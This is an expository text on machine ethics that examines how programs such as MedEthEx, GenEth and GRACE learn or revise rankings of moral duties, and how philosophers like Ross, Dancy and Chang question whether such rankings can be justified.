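The dilemma allowed 18 combinations of values. The program learned a principle from four of them, which researchers supplied with the ethicists' answers, and that principle gave the answer ethicists considered correct in the other 14. Under this principle, the worker should try again if the patient's decision is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. Otherwise the worker should accept the decision.

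MedEthEx's 14 out of 14 is better than METHAD's 75 per cent on unseen cases, but MedEthEx had a much easier task. Its dilemma has only 18 possible combinations, whereas METHAD's cases involved life expectancy, living wills and surrogates. Someone also had to represent each patient's case as three numbers per action before MedEthEx could process it.

Fixed weights cannot reproduce the principle, which lets a fully autonomous refusal prevail over any harm but lets even a slight harm override a refusal that is slightly less autonomous. Suppose that accepting the refusal is better for autonomy by 3 points if it is fully autonomous and by 2 points if it is not, and that a slight harm makes a difference of 2 points and a grave harm 4. For the slight harm to outweigh 2 points of autonomy, a point of harm must weigh more than a point of autonomy. But then the grave harm also outweighs 3 points of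 autonomy, which the principle rules out. Anderson and Anderson report a formal proof that linear weights are not enough to represent such relationships. Baldi and colleagues describe MedEthEx as computing a weighted sum, which therefore does not fit the principle it learned.

The Andersons used the same kind of principle in EthEl, a program that reminds patients to take their medicine. A supervisor enters how much harm or lost benefit a missed dose could cause, and how soon. The values for harm and benefit change over time. When they outweigh the patient's wish to be left alone, EthEl issues another reminder or notifies the supervisor.

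### How the program finds a principle

MedEthEx uses inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning whose output is a set of logical rules. The program looks for rules that cover every positive example and no negative one. Anderson and Anderson, in *GENETH*, go through the procedure for a medication reminder like EthEl. A patient will not take a medicine, and the program must decide whether to notify an overseer. The ethicist has decided three cases. The numbers show how much better the chosen action does on each duty than the rejected one:

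| Case | Chosen action | Avoiding harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The patient will come to harm without the medicine | Notify | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| 2. The medicine would bring a small benefit | Do not notify | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| 3. The medicine would bring a considerable benefit | Notify | 0 | +4 | −2 |

The program then proceeds as follows:

1. It reverses the signs in each case to get a negative example. Case 1, for instance, yields (−2, 0, +2), which describes not notifying when the patient will come to harm.
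2. It starts with one clause that sets the lowest possible minimum for each difference. This clause covers everything.
3. It raises the minimums until the clause no longer covers any negative example.
4. If some positive case has dropped out as well, it adds another clause with the lowest minimums and raises those in the same way.
5. It stops when the clauses together cover all the positive cases and none of the negative ones.

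The result has three clauses. One action is preferable to another if any of these holds:

- it does better on avoiding harm by at least 1;
- it does better on benefit by at least 3;
- its differences are at least −1 on avoiding harm, −3 on benefit and −1 on autonomy.

So the program should notify the overseer if the patient faces harm or would lose a considerable benefit, and otherwise leave the patient alone. Anyone can check by hand that the clauses accept the table's three rows and reject their reversals.

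The minimums are deliberately as low as the examples allow, because a rule requiring exactly +2 on avoiding harm would fit only case 1. The Andersons prefer this method to statistical ones because ethicists agree on few cases and because people can read the resulting clauses.

### What happens between the cases

A principle learned from three judged cases settles many others. In the medication dilemma, notifying may or may not prevent harm, may bring no benefit, a small one or a considerable one, and may or may not go against the patient's wishes, which makes 12 combinations. The learned principle gives a definite and sensible answer in ten of them. In one of the other two, nothing is at stake, so a tie is correct.

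The program gets the last combination wrong. Suppose the medicine would bring a small benefit and the patient does not object to the program notifying anyone. Notifying does some good and has no downside. But under the third clause, neither action falls below any of the minimums, so each is preferable to the other and the program treats them as equal. No training case tested whether a small benefit matters when autonomy is not involved.

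A weighted sum would have avoided this. With weights of 1.5 for avoiding harm, 0.75 for benefit and 1 for autonomy, it reproduces all three of the ethicist's decisions, matches the other definite answers and recommends notifying in the twelfth combination. Clauses are necessary where a duty has a threshold, as with MedEthEx's fully autonomous refusal, but elsewhere they may leave gaps that a sum would fill.

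A more worrying error appears in the main example of the 2014 paper, about a car that can take control from its driver. From six cases, the program learned five clauses. One of them makes an action preferable whenever it does better at keeping the car in its lane, whatever else the action does. The clause comes from a case in which the driver was weaving along an empty road. If staying in the lane would kill a pedestrian and leaving it would hurt nobody, this clause would still make staying preferable. Another clause, about preventing harm to persons, would make leaving preferable, so the result would again be a tie.

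The lane clause fits every training case, but for the wrong reason, since lanes matter mostly because leaving them endangers people. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases don't cover everything an assisted-driving system would face, and they expect further cases to refine the principle. Knowing which cases to add is difficult. With whole-number scales, a program could list every combination in which each action counts as preferable to the other, for the ethicists to judge. The Andersons' software already does something similar when it prompts for cases involving duties, or combinations of duties, that the principle doesn't yet mention.

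### Finding the duties as well

MedEthEx received its duties and their scales from its designers. GenEth, the Andersons' later program, starts with neither and works them out in a dialogue with an ethicist. In the medication example, the dialogue went like this:

1. In case 1, the ethicist says that not notifying involves harm. GenEth infers a duty to minimise harm, with values from −1 to +1.
2. In case 2, the ethicist enters the small benefit, which is absent from the chosen action. GenEth suggests a duty to minimise benefit, the ethicist rejects this, and the program changes it to a duty to maximise benefit.
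3. The chosen action in case 2 now does worse on the only duty involved, which can't be right. GenEth asks what else favours it, and the ethicist adds respect for autonomy.
4. Case 3 has the same values as case 2 and the opposite answer. GenEth asks the ethicist to change one of the answers, add a feature or widen a scale. The ethicist extends the scale for benefit to run from −2 to +2.

By this point GenEth had found the three duties that the earlier work assumed, and a principle that gives answers equivalent to that work's for this dilemma. The Andersons then entered a new case, in which the medicine would help the patient slightly and the patient did not respond at all. The ethicist wanted the program to notify the overseer. The values again matched case 2, so the ethicist added a feature called "interaction", from which GenEth inferred a duty to maximise interaction.

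The ethicist could instead have kept the three duties and entered 0 for autonomy, since a patient who says nothing has not refused. Both repairs remove the contradiction, but they give different results when a patient fails to respond to a reminder about a medicine that makes no difference. The new duty, "maximise interaction", requires a call to the overseer, while the three old duties give no reason for one. The call seems right because the patient may have collapsed, but "maximise interaction" is a poor way to express that concern for the patient's safety.

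GenEth can thus detect that a feature is missing, but a person has to decide what it is. It detects the gap only when two cases have identical values but different answers. If every refusal in the training set came from an adult, the program would not detect that age was missing, and it would apply the principle to a child without warning.

### A test against ethicists

The Andersons tested GenEth's principles by asking five ethicists, including the project's own, the questions that the program had answered. Their test, which they call an Ethical Turing Test, had 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, treatment refusals, search and rescue, and assisted driving. About 60 per cent of the questions came from the training cases.

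The five ethicists agreed with GenEth in 123 of 140 answers, or 88 per cent. All five agreed with it on 17 of the 28 dilemmas, and a majority did on the other 11. The project's ethicist agreed every time, as expected, since that person's judgements had trained the program. Without those answers, agreement falls to 95 of 112, or 85 per cent. The ethicist who agreed least often did so on 21 of the 28 dilemmas.

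The published results give no separate agreement figure for the questions GenEth was not trained on, which are the ones that matter for new patients. About 11 questions were new, so the four outside ethicists gave about 44 answers to them. The overall figure of 88 per cent is compatible with agreement on new questions anywhere from about 61 per cent, if all 17 disagreements fell there, to 100 per cent, if none did.

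The ethicists disagreed most about treatment refusals, the dilemma for which MedEthEx had a perfect score. Anderson and Anderson reply that people are unlikely to leave such a sensitive decision to a machine, and that agreement was clearer in the areas better suited to autonomous systems. Decision-support software is for the sensitive decisions, though. And if programs learn only from dilemmas on which ethicists agree, their training cases will include few of the ones for which a doctor wants advice. (Whether ethicists' agreement gives a principle authority is a further question.)

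### Correcting a program with reasons

An ethicist using GenEth gives a judgment on each case and the values of its features. In more recent work, judges also give their reasons. This helps the program learn more from a small number of cases, because knowing why an action was wrong narrows down what it should learn from each one.

In Dargasz's simulation, the delivery robot starts without knowing that a drowning person is a reason to attempt a rescue. When it ignores a drowning person, a "moral judge" sends back the duty it violated and the fact that was the reason for that duty. The robot adds a rule connecting the two if it has none. It then ranks this rule above every rule it had relied on and adds any priorities that follow by transitivity. If two rules conflict and neither ranks higher, the robot picks one at random, and the judge can then correct the choice.

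After 100 episodes of feedback, the robot had learned both rules and the intended priority between them. But the judge was a program with the rules and their priority written into it. The experiment shows that the update recovers a ranking from a perfectly consistent teacher, in a small grid world where the morally relevant facts are already labelled. Dargasz argues that a person or a group could take the judge's place because giving reasons comes naturally to people, but the experiments used only the program.

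*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to AI systems of almost any design, including large language models. GRACE has three parts. A moral module uses Horty's defaults to determine which types of action are permissible. A decision-making module, which contains the original AI system, chooses an action of a permissible type, and a guard blocks the action if it does not conform. A moral advisor, who may be a person or a committee, supplies corrections from outside.

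Their example is an imaginary therapy assistant, which they say they do not mean as an endorsement of using AI in psychotherapy yet. It starts with two rules. *Privacy* requires it to protect sensitive data, and *Wishes* requires it to follow the patient's explicit wishes. Wishes outranks Privacy. One correction then runs as follows:

1. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is sensitive, so Privacy applies. He has expressed no wish, so Wishes does not.
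2. The moral module permits only actions that protect the location. The assistant can't alert anyone effectively, and it does nothing.
3. The advisor sends feedback with three parts: the assistant did nothing, it should have reported the risk, and the reason is that the harm was foreseeable.
4. The moral module checks whether it had permitted reporting. It had not, so the fault lies in its rules and not in how the other parts carried them out.
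5. It adds a rule, *Report*, which requires the assistant to report foreseeable harm, and ranks Report above Privacy.

The patient later sends the same message with a plea not to intervene. All three rules now apply. Report defeats Privacy, but it also conflicts with Wishes, and nobody has ranked those two. The moral module so permits the assistant either to report the risk or to follow the patient's wish. The decision-making module chooses between these options, and in the example it chooses to report. The guard would still stop the assistant from calling a number that does not belong to an emergency service.

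The record of the correction is easy to follow, and an advisor who dislikes the result can see that a priority is missing. Still, the part of the system whose reasoning nobody can read made the hardest choice in the example. The plea also exposes a flaw in the permitted options. Neither option includes the duty to protect the patient's location, because Report has defeated it. That duty stays defeated even if the assistant follows the patient's wish and reports nothing, although it then no longer conflicts with anything.

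The update can also add rankings the advisor didn't intend. GRACE ranks a new rule above every rule that applied in the criticised case, even those that didn't conflict with it. Suppose the first message had ended with "please answer in Spanish". Wishes would then have applied, and the correction would have ranked Report above Wishes as well, even though answering in Spanish doesn't conflict with reporting. Report would then have automatically overridden the later plea not to intervene. Ranking the new rule only above rules that conflict with it would prevent this.

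GRACE is so far mainly a design with worked examples. Jahn and colleagues mention two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and one for language models, and are developing a full one. They have not yet evaluated how reliably GRACE follows its norms or whether it can use advice from real human overseers.

### Precedents that limit later rankings

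Judges in common-law countries work without a complete code. Each decides one case at a time, for stated reasons, and later judges have to respect the decision. *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* (Ilaria Canavotto and John Horty, 2022) proposes that machines could acquire norms in the same way. Many people could contribute decisions at different times, and none of them would have to rank all the duties.

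In what AI and law researchers call the reason model, a precedent consists of the facts, the outcome and a rule that gives the reason for that outcome. By deciding the case, the judge ranks that reason above every opposing reason present. Adding facts that favour the same outcome can only make a reason stronger. A new decision is allowed if the priorities it creates are consistent with those from earlier decisions.

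Suppose an ethics committee considers a competent patient who refuses a transfusion and will come to serious harm without it. The committee respects the refusal because the patient is competent. Competence now outranks serious harm, with these effects on later patients:

| Later patient | What the precedent requires |
|---|---|
| Competent, has also put the refusal in writing; serious harm | Respect the refusal |
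| Competent; serious harm, and young children depend on the patient | Nothing; the committee may decide either way |
| Not competent, but has put the refusal in writing; serious harm | Nothing; the committee may decide either way |

In the second row, the committee may treat the patient if it cites the harm and the children together as its reason. It cannot cite the harm alone, because that would rank harm above competence and contradict the precedent. So the precedent limits the reasons a committee can give as well as the outcomes it can reach.

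This also helps when reasons have a cumulative effect, because the committee ranks a combination of reasons only when a patient's case presents it. GRACE's correction, by contrast, ranks Report above Privacy in every later case, including one where the patient is hiding from a violent partner who works for the ambulance service. A precedent would leave that case open because the case includes a reason for privacy that the advisor had not considered.

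A drawback is that the program often has no advice to give. If a committee has ten precedents and many relevant facts, most new patients will differ from all ten in some respect that favours the other side. In *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2026) wrote software that computes with this theory and automatically proves properties of it. They also tested the theory on a series of datasets and found that it describes some types of data better than others. To apply it to clinical ethics, somebody would first have to collect the cases.

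### When the judges disagree

A consistency requirement works only while the precedents are consistent. If one committee has ranked competence above serious harm and another has done the opposite, no later decision can make the whole set consistent. Fungwacharakorn, Bourgne and Satoh (2025) note in *An Argumentative Explanation Framework for Generalized Reason Model with Inconsistent Precedents* that theories of precedent generally assume consistent precedents. They work with a generalised reason model that drops this assumption, and use arguments to explain its results.

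Courts have other ways of dealing with conflicting decisions. *Rule-based Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which a program accounts for the date of each decision and the court's place in the hierarchy. Ethics committees also date their decisions, but no supreme committee can overrule the rest, and a later decision on a refused transfusion isn't better just because it is later.

GenEth is stricter and accepts no contradictions, so the ethicist must change an answer, add a feature or widen a scale. This is useful when the two cases differ in a way that nobody had written down, but if two ethicists simply disagree, it encourages them to invent a difference. GRACE and Dargasz's robot have a similar problem when a second advisor teaches the opposite priority, because two rules can't each outrank the other and the feedback doesn't indicate which priority to drop.

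The most recent proposal, *Defeasible Case-Based Reasoning in Ethics* (2026), gives precedents less authority. It criticizes existing models for testing whether precedents force a decision, as they may in law. In ethics, it argues, a precedent only supplies a defeasible argument. A sequent calculus, a system of rules for building proofs line by line, generates presumptive arguments from past cases. The program then compares these arguments using Dung's extensions.

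On this view, the committee's decision about the competent patient would give a later doctor an argument for respecting a similar refusal, and the other committee's decision would give an argument for treatment. If neither argument defeats the other and nothing else attacks them, there are two preferred extensions. The program can then present both precedents without declaring either a mistake, although this gives the doctor less definite advice. A new argument could also defeat a precedent that fits the patient exactly, for example by showing that the committee had misunderstood the risks of transfusion.

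## Whether a ranking or weighting of duties can be justified

Every method so far depends on people to supply a ranking, a set of weights or a stock of judged cases. Some philosophers doubt that a correct ranking exists, including W. D. Ross, whose prima facie duties most of these programs use.

### Ross on judgement

Ross doubted that any rule could settle a particular case, because whether an act is wrong overall depends on all its features together. An act that breaks a promise is prima facie wrong because of that one feature, whatever else is true of it, but nearly every act has some features that tend to make it right and others that tend to make it wrong. He contrasted this with geometry, where an isosceles triangle has two equal angles whatever its size, because no other feature of the triangle tends to make them unequal.

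Ross compared judging an act to judging a poem. A reader can point to a poem's beauties and defects, but can't derive from them how beautiful the whole poem is. An act may also help or harm people nobody has thought of, so the person deciding may not know all the relevant duties. Ross concluded that our sense of duty in a particular case is "highly fallible, but it is the only guide we have".

Ross did not think that relying on opinion to weigh duties made moral decisions a matter of chance, since someone who reflects on the duties involved is more likely to act rightly than someone who follows a whim. He also pointed out that his opponents had to rely on opinion too. Under Moore's theory, people should produce the most good, but when they must choose between knowledge and pleasure, they have only an opinion about which is the greater good. Software that only adds up benefits has the same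 problem, because someone has to decide how many months of life are worth a given loss in quality of life.

If Ross is right that duties have no fixed ranking, "autonomy outranks beneficence" may summarise many past verdicts, but it does not justify the next one. A program could still list the duties that bear on a case.

### Features that change sides

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes Ross as a generalist about prima facie duties and a particularist about overall duty. Jonathan Dancy rejects generalism about both. He holds that a feature's moral effect can vary from case to case, which he calls the holism of reasons in the same encyclopedia's *Moral Particularism*.

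His clearest example concerns belief. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the red appearance is a reason to believe the thing is blue. The drug reverses what the appearance supports, rather than adding a stronger reason that outweighs it. Reasons for action can also reverse. The illegality of an act normally counts against it, but may count in its favour if you are protesting against a law that interferes in private life.

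Prolonging life usually counts in favour of a medical treatment. But for a dying patient who wants to die and is in pain that no drug relieves, the extra weeks may count against it. In that case, a program that gives "prolongs life" a fixed positive weight is wrong however small the weight is, because the weight should be negative.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses a reply from followers of Ross, who say that derived duties may vary but the basic duties behind them do not. On this view, prolonging life matters because it normally benefits the patient, and benefiting the patient always counts in favour of an act. Dancy therefore aims some of his examples at the basic duties. In one, you have promised not to keep your next three promises. In another, wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but Dancy denies that the torturer's sweat gives anyone a reason to do it.

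These examples are less convincing than that of the dying patient, because one could say that the torturer's comfort counts for a little but is far outweighed by what he is doing. But the answer on Ross's behalf is of little help to a programmer, because nearly everything that staff can enter into a clinical program is a derived feature. Length of life, the family's wishes and the firmness of a refusal can each count for an action in one case and against it in another.

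### Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

A ranking may also be impossible for a reason that has nothing to do with changing contexts. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that two options can be "on a par", a relation distinct from being better, worse or equally good. Chang's *Hard Choices* sets out the main argument for this, which she calls the Small Improvement Argument. One of her examples is a patient who must choose between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headache. Only the patient can say which is less painful. With a slightly shorter period of severe pain as the improvement, the argument runs as follows:

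1. The patient judges that seven days of severe pain are neither better nor worse than the year of headache.
2. Six days of severe pain are better than seven.
3. The patient judges that six days of severe pain are still not better than the year of headache.
4. Suppose that seven days of severe pain and the year of headache were equally bad. Then anything better than the seven days would also be better than the headache. By line 2, six days would be better than the headache, which contradicts line 3. So they are not equally bad.
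5. So seven days of severe pain are neither better than, worse than nor equal to the year of headache.

A weighted sum cannot represent these judgements. Let a day of severe pain count as *s* and a day of headache as *h*. If neither of two totals is larger, they are equal, so line 1 gives 7*s* = 365*h*. By line 3, six days of severe pain are not better than the headache, and they cannot be worse, since even seven days are not worse. So 6*s* = 365*h* as well. Subtracting one equation from the other gives *s* = 0, which would mean that severe pain doesn't matter at all.

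Chang distinguishes parity from the lack of a common unit. A lifetime's achievement plainly contributes more to a person's well-being than apple pie does, even though nobody has a unit for comparing them. She also considers two rival explanations of hard choices. The first is that the patient is merely unsure which option is better. Chang replies that people have authority over how things feel to them, so when a choice depends on how the options feel, they may have all the information they need. The second is that it is indeterminate which option is better. She objects that it would then always be rational to settle the matter arbitrarily, which does not do justice to hard choices.

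The argument is strong for pain but weaker for the refused transfusion, where nobody has similar authority to judge how the patient's autonomy compares with the patient's life. Chang holds that people can still be practically certain (certain enough to act) that neither option is better and that the two are not equal, though she accepts that this certainty is harder to reach when more is at stake. An ethics committee that can't rank two life-and-death options may therefore just need to know more.

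### How far the formal methods can answer

A programmer can represent a feature that changes sides. Horty's default theory, in which rules can exclude other rules, needs three lines for the dying patient:

- Default F: if a treatment would prolong life, give it.
- Default G: if the patient is dying in pain that nothing relieves and wants no more time, exclude F.
- Default H: if the patient is dying in pain that nothing relieves and wants no more time, and the treatment would prolong life, do not give it.

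As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, generalists reply to holism that the ways in which context affects reasons may themselves follow rules.

Separate exclusions also avoid one of Dancy's complaints. Someone might defend the duty to keep promises by adding "unless the promised act is immoral" and then "unless the promise was made under duress". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the result is no longer a reason. The promise counts in favour of the act, and the absence of duress is only an enabling condition, which allows the promise to count. A rule with built-in exceptions blurs this difference, while Horty's theory keeps the promise in one default and the duress in another. The philosopher Brad Hooker suggests that the distinction between reasons and enablers is unnecessary, and argues that it would not establish particularism even if it were accepted. The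 distinction still helps reviewers, because they can dispute the effect of duress without reopening whether promises matter.

But the list still grows. Suppose the dying patient wants no more time only because he wrongly believes that his care is costing his family their home. Another default must exclude G and H. If he is right about the home, someone has to decide whether the new default should apply then too. Dancy says in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this process "has no obvious stopping point". Putting exceptions on separate lines makes each one easier to add, but does not show that the additions will ever end.

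A defeasible program can work with an incomplete list of exceptions, because it draws a conclusion when it finds no exception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar proposal by Richard Holton for moral principles. On his reading, "lying is wrong" means that if an act is a lie, "and that's it", the act is wrong. The added clause means that no other moral principle supersedes this one, given the facts. The program's search for opposing rules shows only that none of the rules someone has written supersedes this one. When a patient differs from everyone the rule writers had in mind, the program may find no opposing rule even though Holton's clause is false. A particularist would advise the doctor to consider whether the feature a rule cites matters in this patient's case.

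How fully a finite list of reasons can cover a program's cases depends on what the program is for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that people could not reliably judge new cases unless a finite number of reasons, enablers and defeaters worked in regular ways. Their critics reply that we gain knowledge in other areas without principles, and that even wise people may be less reliable in new cases than the argument assumes. Even if the critics are right about ethics as a whole, a medication reminder handles a narrow range of situations, and a finite list could cover nearly all of them. A program that advises on withdrawing treatment would need a much longer list.

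Berker (2007) argues in *Particular Reasons* that particularists lack a coherent notion of a reason. They deny that anyone can state in finite terms how the reasons in a case combine into a verdict, but if there is no such way of combining reasons, it is hard to say what "counts in favour" means. If Berker is right, there may be a formula for formal methods to capture, but he does not say which one, and it need not be a sum.

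Formalists could also defend their rankings only as guides to decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes guides, which are principles that help people decide, from standards, which explain why acts are right. "Buy low and sell high" explains what success on the stock market consists in, but "have a diversified portfolio" is more useful to an investor. A hospital's ranking only needs to be a guide. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* considers the principle that killing is wrong except in self-defence. Particularists deny that such a principle determines what is right even where it agrees with a verdict based on the features of the case, but a guide only needs to agree with that verdict.

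A review of Dancy's *Ethics without Principles* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a similar possibility, that particularism might be true and ordinary people might still do better with a simpler public code. Dancy's answer is that morality, unlike the World Bank, is not a device that people set up for a purpose. Even if he is right about morality, a hospital protocol is such a device. Its defenders need to show only that doctors give better advice with it than without it, though this still requires some way to recognise bad advice.

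### Leaving some options unranked

The natural reply to Chang is to use a partial order, which leaves some pairs of duties unranked. This gives up part of what Koons and Seung call the Classical Deductivist Model. In *Defeasible Reasoning and Moral Dilemmas*, they say that utilitarians, Kantians and even relativists assume that ethical truth is "consistent and completely determinate". A programmer who insists on ranking every pair of duties assumes something similar.

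Numbers can be part of a partial order. Chang mentions Derek Parfit's idea of imprecise comparability, on which a range of exchange rates might take the place of a single one. Suppose that, for the patient choosing between pains, one day of severe pain is as bad as somewhere between 40 and 80 days of headache. The program recommends an option only if it is better at every rate in the range:

| Days of severe pain | Equivalent in days of headache | Advice, against 365 days of headache |
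|---|---|---|
| 4 | 160–320 | Choose the severe pain |
| 6 | 240–480 | None |
| 7 | 280–560 | None |
| 10 | 400–800 | Choose the headache |

The second and third rows reproduce the judgements that no single pair of weights could. But the limits of 40 and 80 need justifying, just as a single rate did.

"None" is also ambiguous. A program may lack a ranking because the options are on a par, because experts disagree about them, or because nobody has considered them. A doctor should respond differently in each case. The patient's own commitments may reasonably decide between options that are on a par, whereas options nobody has considered still need to be compared. The program should therefore record why a pair is unranked. Chang's argument also provides a partial test, in which one option is made slightly better and people are asked to choose again. If the two options were exactly equal, the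 improved one is now better. If people still can't choose, the options were not equal, but the test doesn't show whether they were on a par or just hard to judge.

### Expert consensus

Anderson and Anderson would train programs only on dilemmas about which ethicists agree. Ross gives a reason to take such agreement seriously. Scientists can check educated opinion against observation, but in ethics we have only the results of careful thought, so "the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people are the data of ethics". On this view, a ranking of duties is wrong if it contradicts verdicts that experts still hold after reflection. METHAD failed this test when it initially advised overriding refusals by competent patients.

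Still, the test supports verdicts on cases better than it supports rankings of duties. One ethicist may respect a patient's refusal out of regard for autonomy, and another because forced treatment would do the patient more harm than good, so their agreement does not show that autonomy outranks beneficence. Moreover, the learning programs use verdicts on particular cases as data, and Ross considered these judgements the least certain.

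Choosing the experts is also difficult. Ross relied on the convictions of "the best people", but it is hard to identify them without already having a view about which convictions are good. If every ethicist on a panel came from a tradition in which families decide for patients, the panel could unanimously conclude that Mrs A.'s daughter should prevail over Mrs A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher David McNaughton thought particularism explained why one might be suspicious of the idea of a moral expert.

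### Surveys of the public

The advice affects patients and carers, so one might ask the public instead. The best-known survey of this kind is the Moral Machine, an online experiment that Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2018. People around the world made about 40 million decisions about whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable accident. On average, they preferred to spare people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The strength of these preferences varied between countries.

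A survey can show that a ranking of duties misrepresents public opinion, and a better sample or a clearer question can make the survey more accurate, but neither shows whether public opinion is right. Participants in the Moral Machine experiment tended to spare people of higher social status. A hospital that prioritised patients by social status would be acting unjustly, even if a large majority supported it.

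Majority opinion may not even amount to a ranking. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three values:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autonomy | Welfare | Fairness |
| 2 | Welfare | Fairness | Autonomy |
| 3 | Fairness | Autonomy | Welfare |

Two thirds of the people prefer autonomy to welfare, two thirds prefer welfare to fairness, and two thirds prefer fairness to autonomy. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. A defeasible logic with transitive priorities cannot use them, because autonomy would have to outrank itself. The designers must then choose another way to combine the individual rankings, and different methods can put different duties first.

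### Agreement among stakeholders

A survey counts preferences people already have, whereas stakeholders who negotiate hear one another's reasons and may accept a ranking that none of them would have put first. Suppose the residents, relatives and staff of a care home agree that a night sensor may override a resident's privacy only if the resident falls. A resident who dislikes the sensor then has a reason to accept it, because they helped set its limits. The Jiminy procedure, which applies rules about which party prevails, could take those rules from such an agreement.

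An objector can challenge an agreed ranking of duties by showing that some affected people took no part in the agreement, or that some participants were misled or pressured. These faults in the process don't establish that another ranking would be better, and a ranking agreed without them may still be unwise.

The people with the most at stake often cannot take part in ranking the duties. Residents with advanced dementia need someone to speak for them, and next year's patients have no say. The choice of representative can settle the ranking before discussion begins. For example, a daughter who wants her mother to live as long as possible would negotiate for different priorities than an advocate who defends the mother's refusal of treatment.

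### Specifying principles

Some bioethicists hope to avoid ranking duties. In a 1990 article, Henry Richardson proposed resolving conflicts by specification, a method Beauchamp and Childress also rely on. Specification means adding details to a principle, such as who should act, when and by what means, until it no longer conflicts with the others in cases of that kind. Because the details are explicit, other people can examine the reasons for them, which is harder when someone just reports that one duty felt weightier.

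For the refused transfusion, a committee could narrow either of the two duties. The duty to prevent harm could become "prevent serious harm, unless a competent patient refuses the treatment," or the duty to respect autonomy could become "respect a competent refusal, unless the patient would die." Either change removes the conflict, but the two give opposite advice. The committee therefore can't use consistency to decide which duty to narrow, and by choosing one it in effect ranks them.

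Richardson holds that a narrower rule must remain recognisably a version of the original principle and fit with one's other norms. Critics can test a rule against these requirements. For example, if a hospital specifies respect for autonomy as following whatever form the patient signed on admission, and patients sign without reading, the rule defeats the purpose of the principle. The test is less useful in the transfusion case, because supporters of each version can say that theirs preserves the purpose of both principles.

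In a 1995 article, Robert Veatch preferred an explicit ranking. He would first balance duties such as respecting autonomy and keeping promises, then give the result priority over doing good and avoiding harm. A patient's refusal of treatment would then prevail over beneficence. Diego Gracia, by contrast, places non-maleficence above autonomy. Both rankings are explicit and easy to program, but neither follows from the principles themselves.

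*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend et al., 2022) turns specification into a procedure for designing software. Developers and experts start from general principles, work out what these require of a particular machine, look for conflicts, and resolve them with "unless" clauses. For example, a care robot should open the curtains when asked, unless the user is undressed. A further clause can make the robot open them anyway if the user is very distressed. The objection that exceptions never end has less force here, because a robot that can do only a few things needs rules only for those. The clauses give distress priority over privacy, but justifying that priority requires a separate argument.

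Specification, like any exception that cancels a duty instead of overriding it, can also remove the record of the losing duty. Once "prevent serious harm" is narrowed to exclude competent refusals, the program has no overridden duty to report when a competent patient refuses a transfusion.

### Reflective equilibrium

A person is in what the political philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium when their general rules and their judgements about cases support one another. They reach it by revising whichever seems less secure when the two conflict. Ross had described part of this process forty years earlier. He thought people should reject a moral conviction only when it conflicts with others that "stand better the test of reflection", just as they reject some sense-perceptions as illusions because they conflict with more accurate ones.

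An ethics committee might proceed like this:

1. It adopts the rule that a competent refusal outranks harm, which fits its judgement about the transfusion.
2. A competent patient with infectious tuberculosis refuses both treatment and isolation. The members are surer that the hospital may isolate the patient than they are of their rule. They change it to say that a competent refusal outranks harm to the patient who refuses.
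3. Another competent patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of a fear that the members find irrational. Their first reaction is to treat the patient anyway. Then they notice that they have respected other refusals that seemed just as irrational to them. They keep the rule and give up the reaction, although the doctor should still talk to the patient again.

The committee revised its rule in the second step and its judgement in the third. This process has an advantage over fitting a rule to expert verdicts, because it can correct the experts as well as the rule. GenEth supports a limited version of the process, since it lets the ethicist change an earlier answer when two cases conflict. The committee can also consider survey results and stakeholders' objections, as claims it has to accept or explain away.

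A ranking fails the test if it conflicts with a judgement that people would keep after considering both. But a second committee might start by believing that doctors must save life whenever they can. It could revise its rules and judgements just as carefully and reach an equilibrium in which a patient's refusal of treatment never outweighs the duty to prevent death. Each committee would think the other's ranking mistaken, though both would be consistent. Ross could say that some of our convictions are knowledge, so one committee may be overlooking something true. Readers who don't share that confidence can conclude only that each ranking fits the beliefs of the people who made it.

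Dancy would question why the committee needed a rule that covers all three patients. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that judgements are consistent as long as they can all be true together. He thinks we can learn from an earlier case what might matter in a new one, but not what must matter there.

### True, fairly chosen and consistently applied

People who dispute a ranking often confuse whether it is correct, whether it was chosen fairly, and whether doctors and software apply it consistently. A ranking can meet any one of these standards and fail the others. A hospital director who imposes the correct ranking without consulting anyone has chosen it unfairly, while residents can fairly choose a mistaken ranking by an open vote. A hospital may also have a correct and fairly chosen ranking but apply it inconsistently, for example by letting consultants ignore it for private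 patients.

The sources of justification bear on different questions. Expert consensus, specification and reflective equilibrium offer evidence that a ranking is true, or at least reasonable. Surveys and stakeholder agreement mainly support a claim that people chose it fairly. Formal methods can contribute something to each question:

| Question | Relevant evidence | What a formal method can do |
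|---|---|---|
| Is the ranking true? | Arguments and considered judgements about cases | Derive what the ranking implies for cases nobody has considered, so that people can judge the results |
| Did people choose it fairly? | Who took part, what they knew and how their views counted | Find circles in majority preferences, and show whether one party's vote decides the result |
| Do doctors and software apply it consistently? | Records of cases and advice | Check derivations, and find patients with the same recorded facts and different advice |

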